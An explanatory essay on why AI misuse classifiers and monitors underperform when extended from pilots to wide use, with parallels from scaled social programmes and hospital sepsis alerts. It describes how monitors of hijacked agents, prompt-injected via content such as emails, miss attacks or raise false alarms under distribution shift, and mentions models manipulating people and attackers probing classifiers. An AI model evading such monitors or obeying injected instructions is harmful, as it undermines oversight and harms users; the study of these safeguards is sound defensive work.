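# Why AI safeguards that work in pilots do worse when extended across products

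## What a pilot measures and what changes when a safeguard is extended

Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), use safeguards to prevent or detect harm. One safeguard might stop a model from answering a request for help with a weapon. Another might flag conversations in which a user seems to be planning violence, or monitor what an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) does on someone's computer. Developers usually try a new safeguard in a pilot, on limited users, traffic, models or products, and extend it if the results look good. They often extend it to new product surfaces, which are the routes by which people or programs reach a model, such as a chat app, a coding tool, or the API through which other companies' software sends requests.

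The pilot is usually the best evidence a developer has of how the safeguard will perform in wide use, but it can mislead. Part of the reason is arithmetic, which applies even if the safeguard's accuracy never changes.

### What the safeguards do

A classifier automatically labels a request or response as allowed or not allowed. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers as versions of Claude, each looking for one kind of policy violation during the conversation. Several can run at once. When one detects a violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from answering. A developer can use a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Probes are small classifiers that use very little compute and read a model's internal activations, the numbers it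 computes on the way to an answer, instead of its text.

A monitor examines conversations or agent actions and raises alerts, with or without blocking anything. Some monitors look across many interactions at once. Anthropic, for example, summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, because some misuse, such as an automated influence operation, looks harmful only in aggregate.

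Safeguards can also depend on human reviewers. Noor Al-Sibai of the news site Futurism quoted OpenAI's statement that conversations of users who plan to harm others go to "a small team trained on our usage policies". The team can ban accounts, and OpenAI may refer an imminent threat to the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. If reviewers read only what automated systems send them, the number of alerts determines how many reviewers a company needs.

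### The figures that come out of a pilot

Most classifiers and monitors produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. At any threshold, the system has two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag. Recall is one minus the miss rate, so a classifier that misses 10% of harmful requests has a recall of 90%.

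Developers also measure how much computing power a safeguard uses and how often it refuses requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's misuse classifiers, reports that an earlier version used 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that both the added computation and the refusals limited how widely anyone could practically deploy the system.

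Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful, and people easily confuse it with the false positive rate. A false positive rate of 1% means that the classifier flags one harmless case in every hundred. It does not mean that one flag in a hundred is wrong. The share of wrong flags depends also on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful before any flagging. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

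$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

The numerator counts the harmful cases the classifier catches, and the denominator adds the harmless ones it flags by mistake. When harm is rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is nearly one, so most flagged cases are harmless unless *f* is tiny too.

Two more terms, distribution shift and coverage, describe what can differ between the pilot and wide use. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was built or tested on and those it receives in use, such as longer conversations, another language, or a new tool. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that a safeguard examines. A monitor with 90% recall that examines half of the relevant activity will find about 45% of the harm, assuming harm is as common in the half it does not examine.

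### One classifier at two scales

Suppose a developer pilots a classifier on 10,000 conversations a day, of which 1 in 100 is harmful. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Each day it flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 48% of its 189 alerts are correct. If each alert takes 5 minutes to review, the day's alerts take just under 16 hours, which requires three reviewers who each read alerts for 6 hours a day.

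The developer extends the classifier, without changing it, to 10 million conversations a day. Harm is rarer in this wider traffic, at 1 conversation in 10,000.

| | Pilot | After extension |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alerts (recall 90%) | 90 | 900 |
| False alerts (false positive rate 1%) | 99 | 99,990 |
| Precision | 48% | 0.9% |
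| Review time a day | about 16 hours | about 8,400 hours |
| Reviewers needed | 3 | about 1,400 |

Reviewers spend about 10 minutes for every harmful conversation they find in the pilot, and more than nine hours after the safeguard is extended. If the company keeps three reviewers, or even thirty, the queue of unread alerts grows every day.

In the example, the growth in traffic made the review team large, and the fall in the base rate raised the share of flagged conversations that were false alarms. Had traffic grown a thousandfold with the base rate still at 1 in 100, precision would have stayed at 48%. The company would have needed even more reviewers, about 2,600, but they would have found 90,000 harmful conversations a day.

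The hundredfold fall in the base rate is an assumption of the example, and the rate could instead rise if a new product attracted people with bad intentions. But a developer who pilots a safeguard where trouble is likely, such as on one risky topic or on accounts already under suspicion, should expect the rate to drop when the safeguard is extended to everyone else. Some of the harms that companies look for are as rare as the example assumes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures are for distress, not misuse, and OpenAI warned that they may change materially, since a small difference in measurement changes the result a lot when events are this rare.

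To keep the pilot's precision after extension, the developer in the example could have no more than 990 false alerts for its 900 true ones. Out of 9,999,000 harmless conversations, that is a false positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the pilot's. The company would then need 27 reviewers, which is many more than the pilot's three but still feasible. A better classifier might achieve this rate. Raising the threshold might too, but it usually lowers recall, by an amount that depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless conversations overlap.

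The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Two decades later Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that the field still had no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. Even people who know the theory keep making the mistake. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models that look for malicious commands. The researchers who tried them out got far more false positives than they had expected, which they attributed to the base rate. They advised accepting the false alarms and having human analysts sift them, because a stricter model might miss a real attack. That is sensible advice for a team facing 189 alerts a day, but few companies would employ enough analysts to sift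 100,000.

### What tests of AI monitors leave out

Published evaluations of AI safeguards tend to contain a far higher share of harmful cases than real traffic would. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of systems that detect compromised or misbehaving agents. A typical case is an agent that has obeyed instructions an attacker hid in something it read, such as an email. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

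The researchers then tested their own detectors. One scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session about 88% of the time. At its threshold, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. On the test set, where about half the sessions were attacks, those rates give a precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks) of roughly 80%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, it would be 0.4%.

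Other kinds of AI checker have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for bad references in papers, reports that at a base rate of 2%, about 24 of every 25 entries flagged by one AI citation checker would be false alarms. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which tested AI judges on hidden manipulation by language models, reports that precision collapses when only 5% of cases are manipulative. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) asked monitors to predict a model's unethical action before the model carried it out. At an assumed base rate of 8%, no monitor combined a miss rate of 25% or less with a precision of at least 70%.

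All four studies calculated these precisions from a formula and a chosen base rate, rather than measuring them on a live stream of alerts. The calculation is sound as long as recall and the false positive rate stay the same as in the test. On that assumption, *HALLMARK* concludes that the ranking of tools holds at any base rate and only the precision changes. A pilot can therefore show which of two classifiers is better but give little evidence of whether either is usable.

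### When the error rates move as well

The assumption often fails. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors trained on agents that used a known set of tools. They hid the tools' names at test time, as if every tool were new, and kept the thresholds unchanged. The false positive rate of the detector described above rose from 19% to 66%. A second detector, which read the sequence of tool calls, had been clearly better at first, but its false positive rate rose from under 5% to 74%, and it then ranked sessions worse than the simpler detector. A team can therefore choose the wrong classifier from pilot results if the wider traffic differs enough from the pilot's.

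Even a change in the mix of harmless sessions can make a safeguard do worse. The same study separated ordinary harmless sessions from "hard negatives", which are harmless but more difficult to classify. The simpler detector wrongly flagged 12% of the ordinary sessions and 39% of the difficult ones. Because a false positive rate is an average over all harmless sessions, it will rise in a new product that has more of the difficult kind, even if the classifier flags each kind at the same rate as before.

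It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial safeguards, because the detectors were simple, the test sessions were synthetic, and hiding every tool name is an extreme case. The researchers caution that the findings may not carry over to real deployments. But developers report similar weaknesses in their own products. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the places where its safeguards need strengthening, and a pilot made up mainly of short chats would be unlikely to reveal that weakness.

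### How errors add up for one user

A company sees error rates across all its traffic, but a user sees only their own requests, and over time even a small rate becomes noticeable. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, someone who sends 20 of them has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰) of at least one false flag. A programmer whose coding tool sends 1,000 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

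This matters when a safeguard is extended because people make many more requests in some products than in others. A rate that chat users in a pilot hardly notice can become a regular nuisance in a coding tool. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives real rates to put into the formula. The earlier system raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and the newer one refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 1,000 requests, 98% of users would get at least one wrongful refusal at the older rate and 39% at the newer one.

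The sums assume that errors are independent, which they probably are not. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard oncology vocabulary set off its protections. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a downgrade to a weaker model after the question "What is protein?", though a later attempt got a normal answer. If biology words trigger the classifier, biologists will run into it repeatedly and most other people never will. If all the false flags fall on one user in twenty, an average rate of 0.1% means 20 false flags per 1,000 requests for each of those users and none for the rest. Far fewer than 63% of heavy users would then get a false flag, but the product would barely work for those who do. A pilot with no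 biologists would miss the problem.

A classifier's flag rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per session. Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions would trigger the fallback. A classifier that flags 0.1% of requests, again assuming independent errors, would flag about 5% of sessions with 50 requests each.

### Five things that "underperforms at scale" can mean

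A complaint that a safeguard worked in the pilot but fell short afterwards could describe any of four situations, or it could be wrong.

1. The pilot figure was too high. The safeguard never did as well as the developer thought, even on the pilot's own kind of traffic. A small sample can produce this by luck. So can measuring performance on the same data that set the threshold: Abbasi and colleagues chose a threshold that caught 80% of the attacks in their training data, and one detector then caught only 68% of fresh attacks from the same benchmark.
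2. The safeguard errs more in new conditions. The pilot figure was right for the pilot, but the wider traffic contains longer inputs, other tools or different users, and recall falls or the false positive rate rises.
3. The error rates hold but the burden grows. This is the worked example. The classifier catches 90% of harm before and after, while reviewers, users or computing budgets carry a load that the pilot never put on them.
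4. Nobody extended the safeguard to where it was needed. It may work perfectly well on everything it examines, and the harm happens somewhere else. Sometimes the limit is deliberate: OpenAI has confined one of its methods for recognising risk that builds up over time to self-harm and harm to others, and says it may explore similar methods for biology or cyber safety.
5. The safeguard held up or improved. Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse fewer harmless queries than the earlier ones, and the added computing cost fell from 23.7% to about 1%. The company had redesigned the system in between, so the credit goes to the redesign and not to scale.

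The economist John List uses the term "voltage effect" for the change in a programme's effect when it is scaled up, which is usually a fall. For AI safeguards, it is useful to ask which of the five outcomes produced the fall, because their remedies have little in common. Adding reviewers will not help if a monitor doesn't cover half the agents, and retraining a classifier will not correct a pilot result that was due to chance. The seven cases below are grouped by these outcomes, though a case can belong to more than one group.

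Sorting them properly requires recall and the false positive rate at the same threshold in both settings, plus the base rate and the coverage. Companies seldom publish all of these, and often publish only a count of actions. For instance, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That count shows the scale of enforcement, but not how many of the bans were mistakes or how many harmful accounts the company never found.

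## Social programmes that lost their effect at scale

Researchers who evaluate schools, health campaigns and welfare offices have often measured a programme's effect both in a small trial and in wider use, while AI companies seldom publish both measurements. The effect in wider use is frequently smaller. In a Jamaican trial with fewer than 70 children, home visits to encourage young children's mental development had large benefits later in life. The Center for Global Development's *Scaling Programs Effectively*, a review of two books on scaling, reports that the effect fell by more than two-thirds in a similar programme for 700 children in Colombia, and fell further in one for 70,000 in Peru.

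The effect may have shrunk for several reasons. The Jamaican researchers may have used more sensitive tests of child development. They may also have counted only the children who received visits, while the later studies included families who declined them. According to the review, the most likely reason is that the quality of the visitors' work fell as the programme expanded, because their training and supervision grew weaker.

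### The five causes

In a 2017 model, the economists Omar Al-Ubaydli and John List and their colleague Dana Suskind sorted the reasons programmes lose their effect at scale into four categories: errors in statistical inference, the population, the situation, and spillovers. The TMW Center's *An Economic Framework of Scaling* summarises the model. List later added a fifth category, the cost of supply. He told the University of Chicago podcast *Big Brains* that people who studied scaling had looked at whether benefits fell and had ignored costs.

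A false positive is a pilot that seems to show an effect where there is none. List (2022), in *The Voltage Effect*, gives the example of D.A.R.E., an American programme that sent police officers into schools to teach children to refuse drugs. A 1985 study of 1,777 children in Honolulu had favourable results, with a calculated 2% chance of a false positive, and a study in Los Angeles soon had similar results. About 43 million children went through the programme over 24 years, but later research found no meaningful effect on drug use. List treats this as a statistical error in the early research. However, chance alone is a weak explanation for favourable results in two cities, and flaws in the studies' design or analysis seem at least as likely.

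The people in a pilot may differ from those who join later. In *Will It Scale?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Al-Ubaydli and List point out that households that sign up early for an energy-saving scheme tend to be the keenest to save energy. The conditions in a pilot can also differ from those in a larger programme. In *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs*, List (2026) describes preschool pilots with master's-level teachers and one adult for every four children, whereas public programmes often have one for every eight or more.

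Spillovers are effects that people in a programme have on one another or on outsiders, and they may not appear at all in a small pilot. When List was chief economist at Uber, the company let 5% of drivers in some cities receive tips through its app. Those drivers earned more per hour and worked longer. When Uber extended tipping to every driver, they all worked longer and so spent more time driving around without passengers. According to List's summary of his book, hourly pay ended up no different from before.

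The fifth cause is that supply costs can rise with scale, especially when a programme depends on skilled staff. List's preschool in Chicago Heights hired 30 teachers the same way the local school district did. A programme that needed 30,000 would have to accept weaker candidates or raise pay enough to attract good ones from other careers. List estimates that early childhood programmes can cost 50% to 200% more per child at scale than in the pilot, partly because pilots use donated buildings and cheap student labour.

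### Why the best pilots disappoint

Some of the fall in effect would happen even if the people served, the staff and the costs stayed the same, because of how organisations choose which programmes to extend.

Suppose an education ministry pilots nine tutoring schemes. Three raise the exam pass rate by 2 percentage points, three by 4 and three by 6. The pilots are small, so their results are imprecise. In each group of three, one result is 3 points too low, one is correct and one is 3 points too high.

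| True effect | Result if the pilot reads low | Result if the pilot is right | Result if the pilot reads high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 points | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 points | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The ministry extends the three schemes with the best pilot results, which are 9, 7 and 6 points, an average of 7.3. Their true effects are 6, 4 and 6 points, an average of 5.3, so the ministry will see the effect drop by more than a quarter even though the schemes have not changed. The pilots were measured honestly, and the average result across all nine was correct, at 4 points. But a pilot was more likely to be selected if chance error raised its result, so the selected pilots tend to have results that are too high.

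Larger pilots reduce the problem. If the errors were half a point instead of 3 points, the ministry would pick the three schemes that are truly best and their average result would be right, though the top result would still be half a point too high.

There is a general formula for the case in which both the true effects and the pilot errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If *x* is a pilot's result, *μ* the average true effect of all the candidates, *τ*² the variance of the true effects and *σ*² the variance of the pilot errors, then

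$$\text{expected true effect} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - \mu)$$

When the errors vary as much as the true effects do, half of a pilot's lead over the average candidate should remain. A pilot that comes out 4 points above the average candidate should then deliver, on average, only 2 points above it, though a particular programme can still beat its pilot. Behavioural economics writer Jason Collins (2023), reviewing List's book in *John List's The Voltage Effect*, notes that simple statistical corrections exist for exaggerated results of this kind. These corrections require an organisation to keep a record of the pilots it rejected.

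### Nudges in journals and in government

The best evidence on how much selection matters comes from nudges, which are small changes, such as a reminder or a clearer letter, that steer people's behaviour without forbidding anything or changing financial incentives much. After researchers published many successful trials, governments set up "nudge units" to use nudges more widely. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared the published trials with the work of two of the largest units in the United States.

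The units gave the researchers the results of every trial they had run, including the failures. The researchers kept the 126 that met common criteria, such as random assignment and a yes-or-no outcome, and applied the same criteria to trials from two earlier reviews of the academic literature. Most of the figures below come from the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020).

| | Trials in academic journals | Nudge-unit trials |
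|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Median participants per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect the median trial had an 80% chance of detecting | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Take-up without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

A trial with 484 people per nudge will usually miss an effect of 1 or 2 points. If researchers mainly write up statistically significant results, the small trials that are published will be those that found big effects, some of them by luck. In the journal sample, papers whose strongest result fell just above the usual cut-off for significance outnumbered those just below it by more than four to one, a sign of this selection. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a 10% chance of publication.

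In the 2022 version, selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest is explained by differences between the nudges, such as the academics' greater use of face-to-face contact, while the units relied on letters and emails. In the 2020 version, selective publication could account for the whole gap, so the share depends a good deal on the statistical model. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because face-to-face trials tended to be small.

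The study measures how far a reader of the journals would have overestimated the effect of a typical government nudge. The drop from 8.7 points to 1.4 does not show that any individual nudge lost its effect, because the units did not repeat the published trials. Forecasters asked to predict the nudge units' average gave a median of 4 points, though people who ran nudges for a living were much closer, at 1.95.

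The programmes kept working, and an effect of 1.4 points is still useful when an extra letter costs almost nothing. Most of the apparent decline came from pilot figures that were too high, the first outcome described in the previous section.

### Teachers in Kenya and California

Earlier trials had found that pupils learned more when their school received an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract. During a nationwide reform of teacher hiring in Kenya, Tessa Bold and co-authors (2018) randomly assigned schools to get such a teacher from either an international charity or the government, on identical contract terms. The charity's teachers raised test scores significantly, but the government's had no effect, a difference that selection cannot explain.

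Differences in the teachers' backgrounds explained little of this. Bold and her co-authors attributed the loss mainly to political and bureaucratic opposition, which delayed the government's programme and led people to interpret the same contract differently. This is a failure of the situation, List's third cause. The nudge study found a milder version of the same problem. Staff at the nudge units reported stricter institutional constraints than the academics did, and said their interventions were further from the design they would have preferred.

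In the 1980s, Tennessee's STAR experiment randomly assigned pupils in about 80 schools to classes of 13 to 17 or of 22 to 25, and those in the small classes learned more. In 1996 California began paying schools to cut classes in the early grades from around 30 pupils to 20. This led to a shortage of teachers, because districts across the state needed more of them at the same time, and many districts hired people with no experience.

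Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin (2009) used year-to-year differences in class size to separate the effect of smaller classes from the effect of the new teachers. Smaller classes raised scores in mathematics and reading, but the growing share of teachers with neither experience nor full certification reduced the gain, particularly in schools with many poor and minority pupils. The study was not randomised, so its estimates are less secure than those from Tennessee's STAR experiment, and some of the loss would presumably have faded as the new teachers learned the job. Still, STAR could not have revealed the problem, because 80 schools can recruit without exhausting a state's supply of good teachers.

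### Do 50 to 90 percent of results "lose voltage"?

List writes in a 2026 paper that, by one estimate, between 50% and 90% of results across many disciplines lose voltage (become less effective) at scale. The paper later describes the evidence as documenting voltage drops of 50% to 90%. The first range is the share of programmes that decline and the second is the size of the decline, yet the paper cites List's 2022 book for both. If 90% of programmes each lost 5% of their effect, the first statement would be true, but the losses would be too small to concern most policymakers.

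The lower end of the first range is also unsurprising. If pilots are as likely to overestimate an effect as to underestimate it, about half of all programmes will fall short of their pilot result by chance, even without selection or any problem of scale.

A report by Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews evaluations of social programmes, gives similar percentages. Of 13,000 trials of new products and strategies at Google and Microsoft, 80% to 90% reportedly found no significant effect. Close to 90% of the 90 educational interventions that one US federal institute had put through randomised trials had weak or no effects. These figures show that most new ideas fail a rigorous test, but not how many work in a pilot and then fade. The report also says that in various medical fields, larger or better trials overturned 50% to 80% of initial positive results. This is closer to an effect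 fading at scale, but the later trials were stricter tests rather than wider rollouts.

Collins's main complaint about the book is that List, who made his name by insisting on experiments, supports his claims about scaling with experience and anecdotes. For example, List blames the collapse of the chef Jamie Oliver's restaurant chain on a founder who had taken on too much, but Collins replies that nobody has shown what caused it. Collins still finds the five causes sensible, as does the Center for Global Development's review. The review calls the idea that "nothing scales" an overstatement because many programmes have worked at scale. It is reasonable to conclude that declines are common, but the 50% to 90% range has too little support to be used as a forecast for any particular programme, let alone for a safeguard.

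### The theory in 2026

In the abstract of their 2019 paper, *The Science of Using Science*, Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind challenge researchers to estimate how much each threat matters in practice. List's 2026 paper partly specifies what to estimate, because it represents several of the causes separately in a model of early childhood programmes.

In the model, a child's skills at one age help to produce skills at the next. If a programme's quality falls by a share *v* when it expands, the share of the pilot's effect that remains is

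$$(1 - v)^{1+\beta}$$

where *β* measures how strongly earlier skills feed into later ones. With *β* at 0.7 and a 30% fall in quality, 55% of the effect remains. (The paper says that such a pilot overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.1, but the formula gives 1.8.) If each place also costs 50% more, a pilot that returned $8 for every dollar would return about $2.90 at scale. A moderate fall in quality and a moderate rise in cost are enough to remove nearly two-thirds of the return.

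The 30% figure is an illustration, not a measurement. List compares the model's predictions with recent studies and finds broad support, but a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute, which he directs, describes the work as theoretical and "only a first step". As a remedy, he proposes testing programmes under ordinary conditions from the start. According to the brief, real examples of success should accumulate over time.

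### What carries over to software safeguards

A classifier is much easier to copy than a preschool. Every copy has the same parameters, and the extra cost is mostly computing power. The automated part of a safeguard therefore largely avoids the problem California had, where expansion meant relying on less experienced staff.

AI safeguards that rely on people also become harder to staff as they expand. The review team in the previous section's worked example grew from three to about 1,400, and a company hiring that many people so quickly could hardly expect them all to judge as well as the first three. Labelling, in which people mark examples as harmful or harmless to train and test a classifier, is hard to expand when it requires a virologist or a fluent speaker of a less common language. Tuning also takes skill. In a pilot, the engineers who built the classifier may review its mistakes every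 day and adjust the threshold, but they cannot give dozens of products the same attention.

These losses compound. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations and reviewers recognise 90% of those, the company acts on 81% of all harmful conversations. If both rates fall to 80%, it acts on 64%.

An intervention that is easy to copy is still subject to selection bias. Nudges are easy to copy, yet the effects reported in journals were several times too large. A developer that tries five classifiers and extends the one with the best score faces the same problem as the ministry with its tutoring schemes. Large software pilots make the false positive rate easier to measure because they include plenty of harmless traffic. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the number of harmful cases. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, a pilot on 100,000 contains only about ten harmful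 ones, and each one the classifier misses lowers measured recall by about 10 percentage points.

The Kenyan result suggests a further risk, though the comparison is looser. A research team may run a pilot and then hand the same code to a product team that has other priorities, answers alerts more slowly or turns the safeguard off when customers complain. Protection would then be weaker even though the classifier was the same.

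Spillovers could be worse for AI safeguards than for most social programmes, because some of the people affected want the safeguard to fail. An attacker who meets the same classifier in every product has good reason to look for a way past it, and anyone who finds one can share it. A pilot that covers a small part of the traffic for a few weeks may end before anyone has tried to get past the classifier.

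## Hospital alarms and screening tools outside the sites that built them

Hospitals, like AI companies, use classifiers to find a few serious cases among many ordinary ones and alert someone. Medicine has better evidence on how this works in practice, because researchers who didn't build the tools have measured them in use and studied how doctors and nurses respond.

The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had tested it properly.

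### The Epic model at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model raised alerts in 6,971 of all stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

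It therefore caught 843 cases, and about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Clinicians had already given antibiotics in time in all but 183 of those cases, so staff would have had to look into about 38 alerts to find one patient whom the model could have helped get antibiotics sooner.

The researchers also measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Since the AUC does not depend on any one threshold or on how common sepsis is, a hospital cannot use it to predict the number of alerts.

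### Why the developer's figure was higher

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the two sides had defined sepsis differently, and he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work.

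The timing matters because a doctor's response to suspected sepsis appears in the patient's record. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise after a doctor prescribed them. A test that counts those later scores mistakes the doctor's judgement for the model's prediction, a problem researchers call label leakage.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much late scores affected the model's measured performance. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and calculated the model's performance three times, discarding more of the late scores each time.

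| Scores counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores from before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the strictest count, the model found sepsis about as well as picking patients at random would have. Early scores also draw on fewer test results, which would make any model less accurate. Still, the AUC ranges from very good to useless across the rows, even though the hospital, software and alert threshold stay the same.

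Much of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's could therefore come from differences in how each side measured, rather than from the tool performing worse at a new hospital. Epic's figure overstated how well the tool did what hospitals wanted, which was to warn them of cases they had not noticed. AI developers could make the same mistake by testing a misuse classifier on whole conversations, including replies in which the model has already refused. The classifier may then score well by recognising refusals and look better at detecting misuse than it is.

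### More alerts from fewer patients

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) then counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems, with a limit of one alert per patient per day. It compared the three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

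Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients. This would raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients who were sicker than usual.

The study did not measure accuracy, so many of the alerts may have been correct. They would have overloaded nurses either way, and the procedures they triggered were mostly designed for bacterial infections. The same software can produce many more alerts when the mix of patients changes, even if there are fewer patients.

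### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

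| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUCs were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from its own tests. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

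Alert thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one cannot safely copy another's. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and the lowest false positive rate, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because its base rate was less than a third of Oregon's.

The model also cannot reliably score patients in the first hour if they have no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded from these figures patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, recall at Michigan drops from 60% to about 42%.

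The definition of sepsis still affects how well a prediction model appears to perform. In a trial at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, a model ran silently, scoring patients without showing anyone the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared its scores from 198,494 visits with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

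The mix of patients also mattered. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients later admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. These easy cases raise the overall figure, much as ordinary harmless sessions made the agent detectors in the first section look better.

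Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false or unhelpful alerts may start to ignore them, including the ones that matter, which is called alert fatigue. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguished two ways this might happen. Staff may have too much to do to sort the useful alerts from the rest, or they may get used to an alert they have seen many times. Extra staff would help with overload but might do little about habit.

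Most of the evidence comes from observation and interviews. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found 48 studies that looked at alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some nurses ignored alarms, and some hospitals turned them off because staff found them exhausting. These studies show that the problem is common, but a busy ward has more alarms and less time to answer them, so it is hard to say how much of the neglect is due to false alarms.

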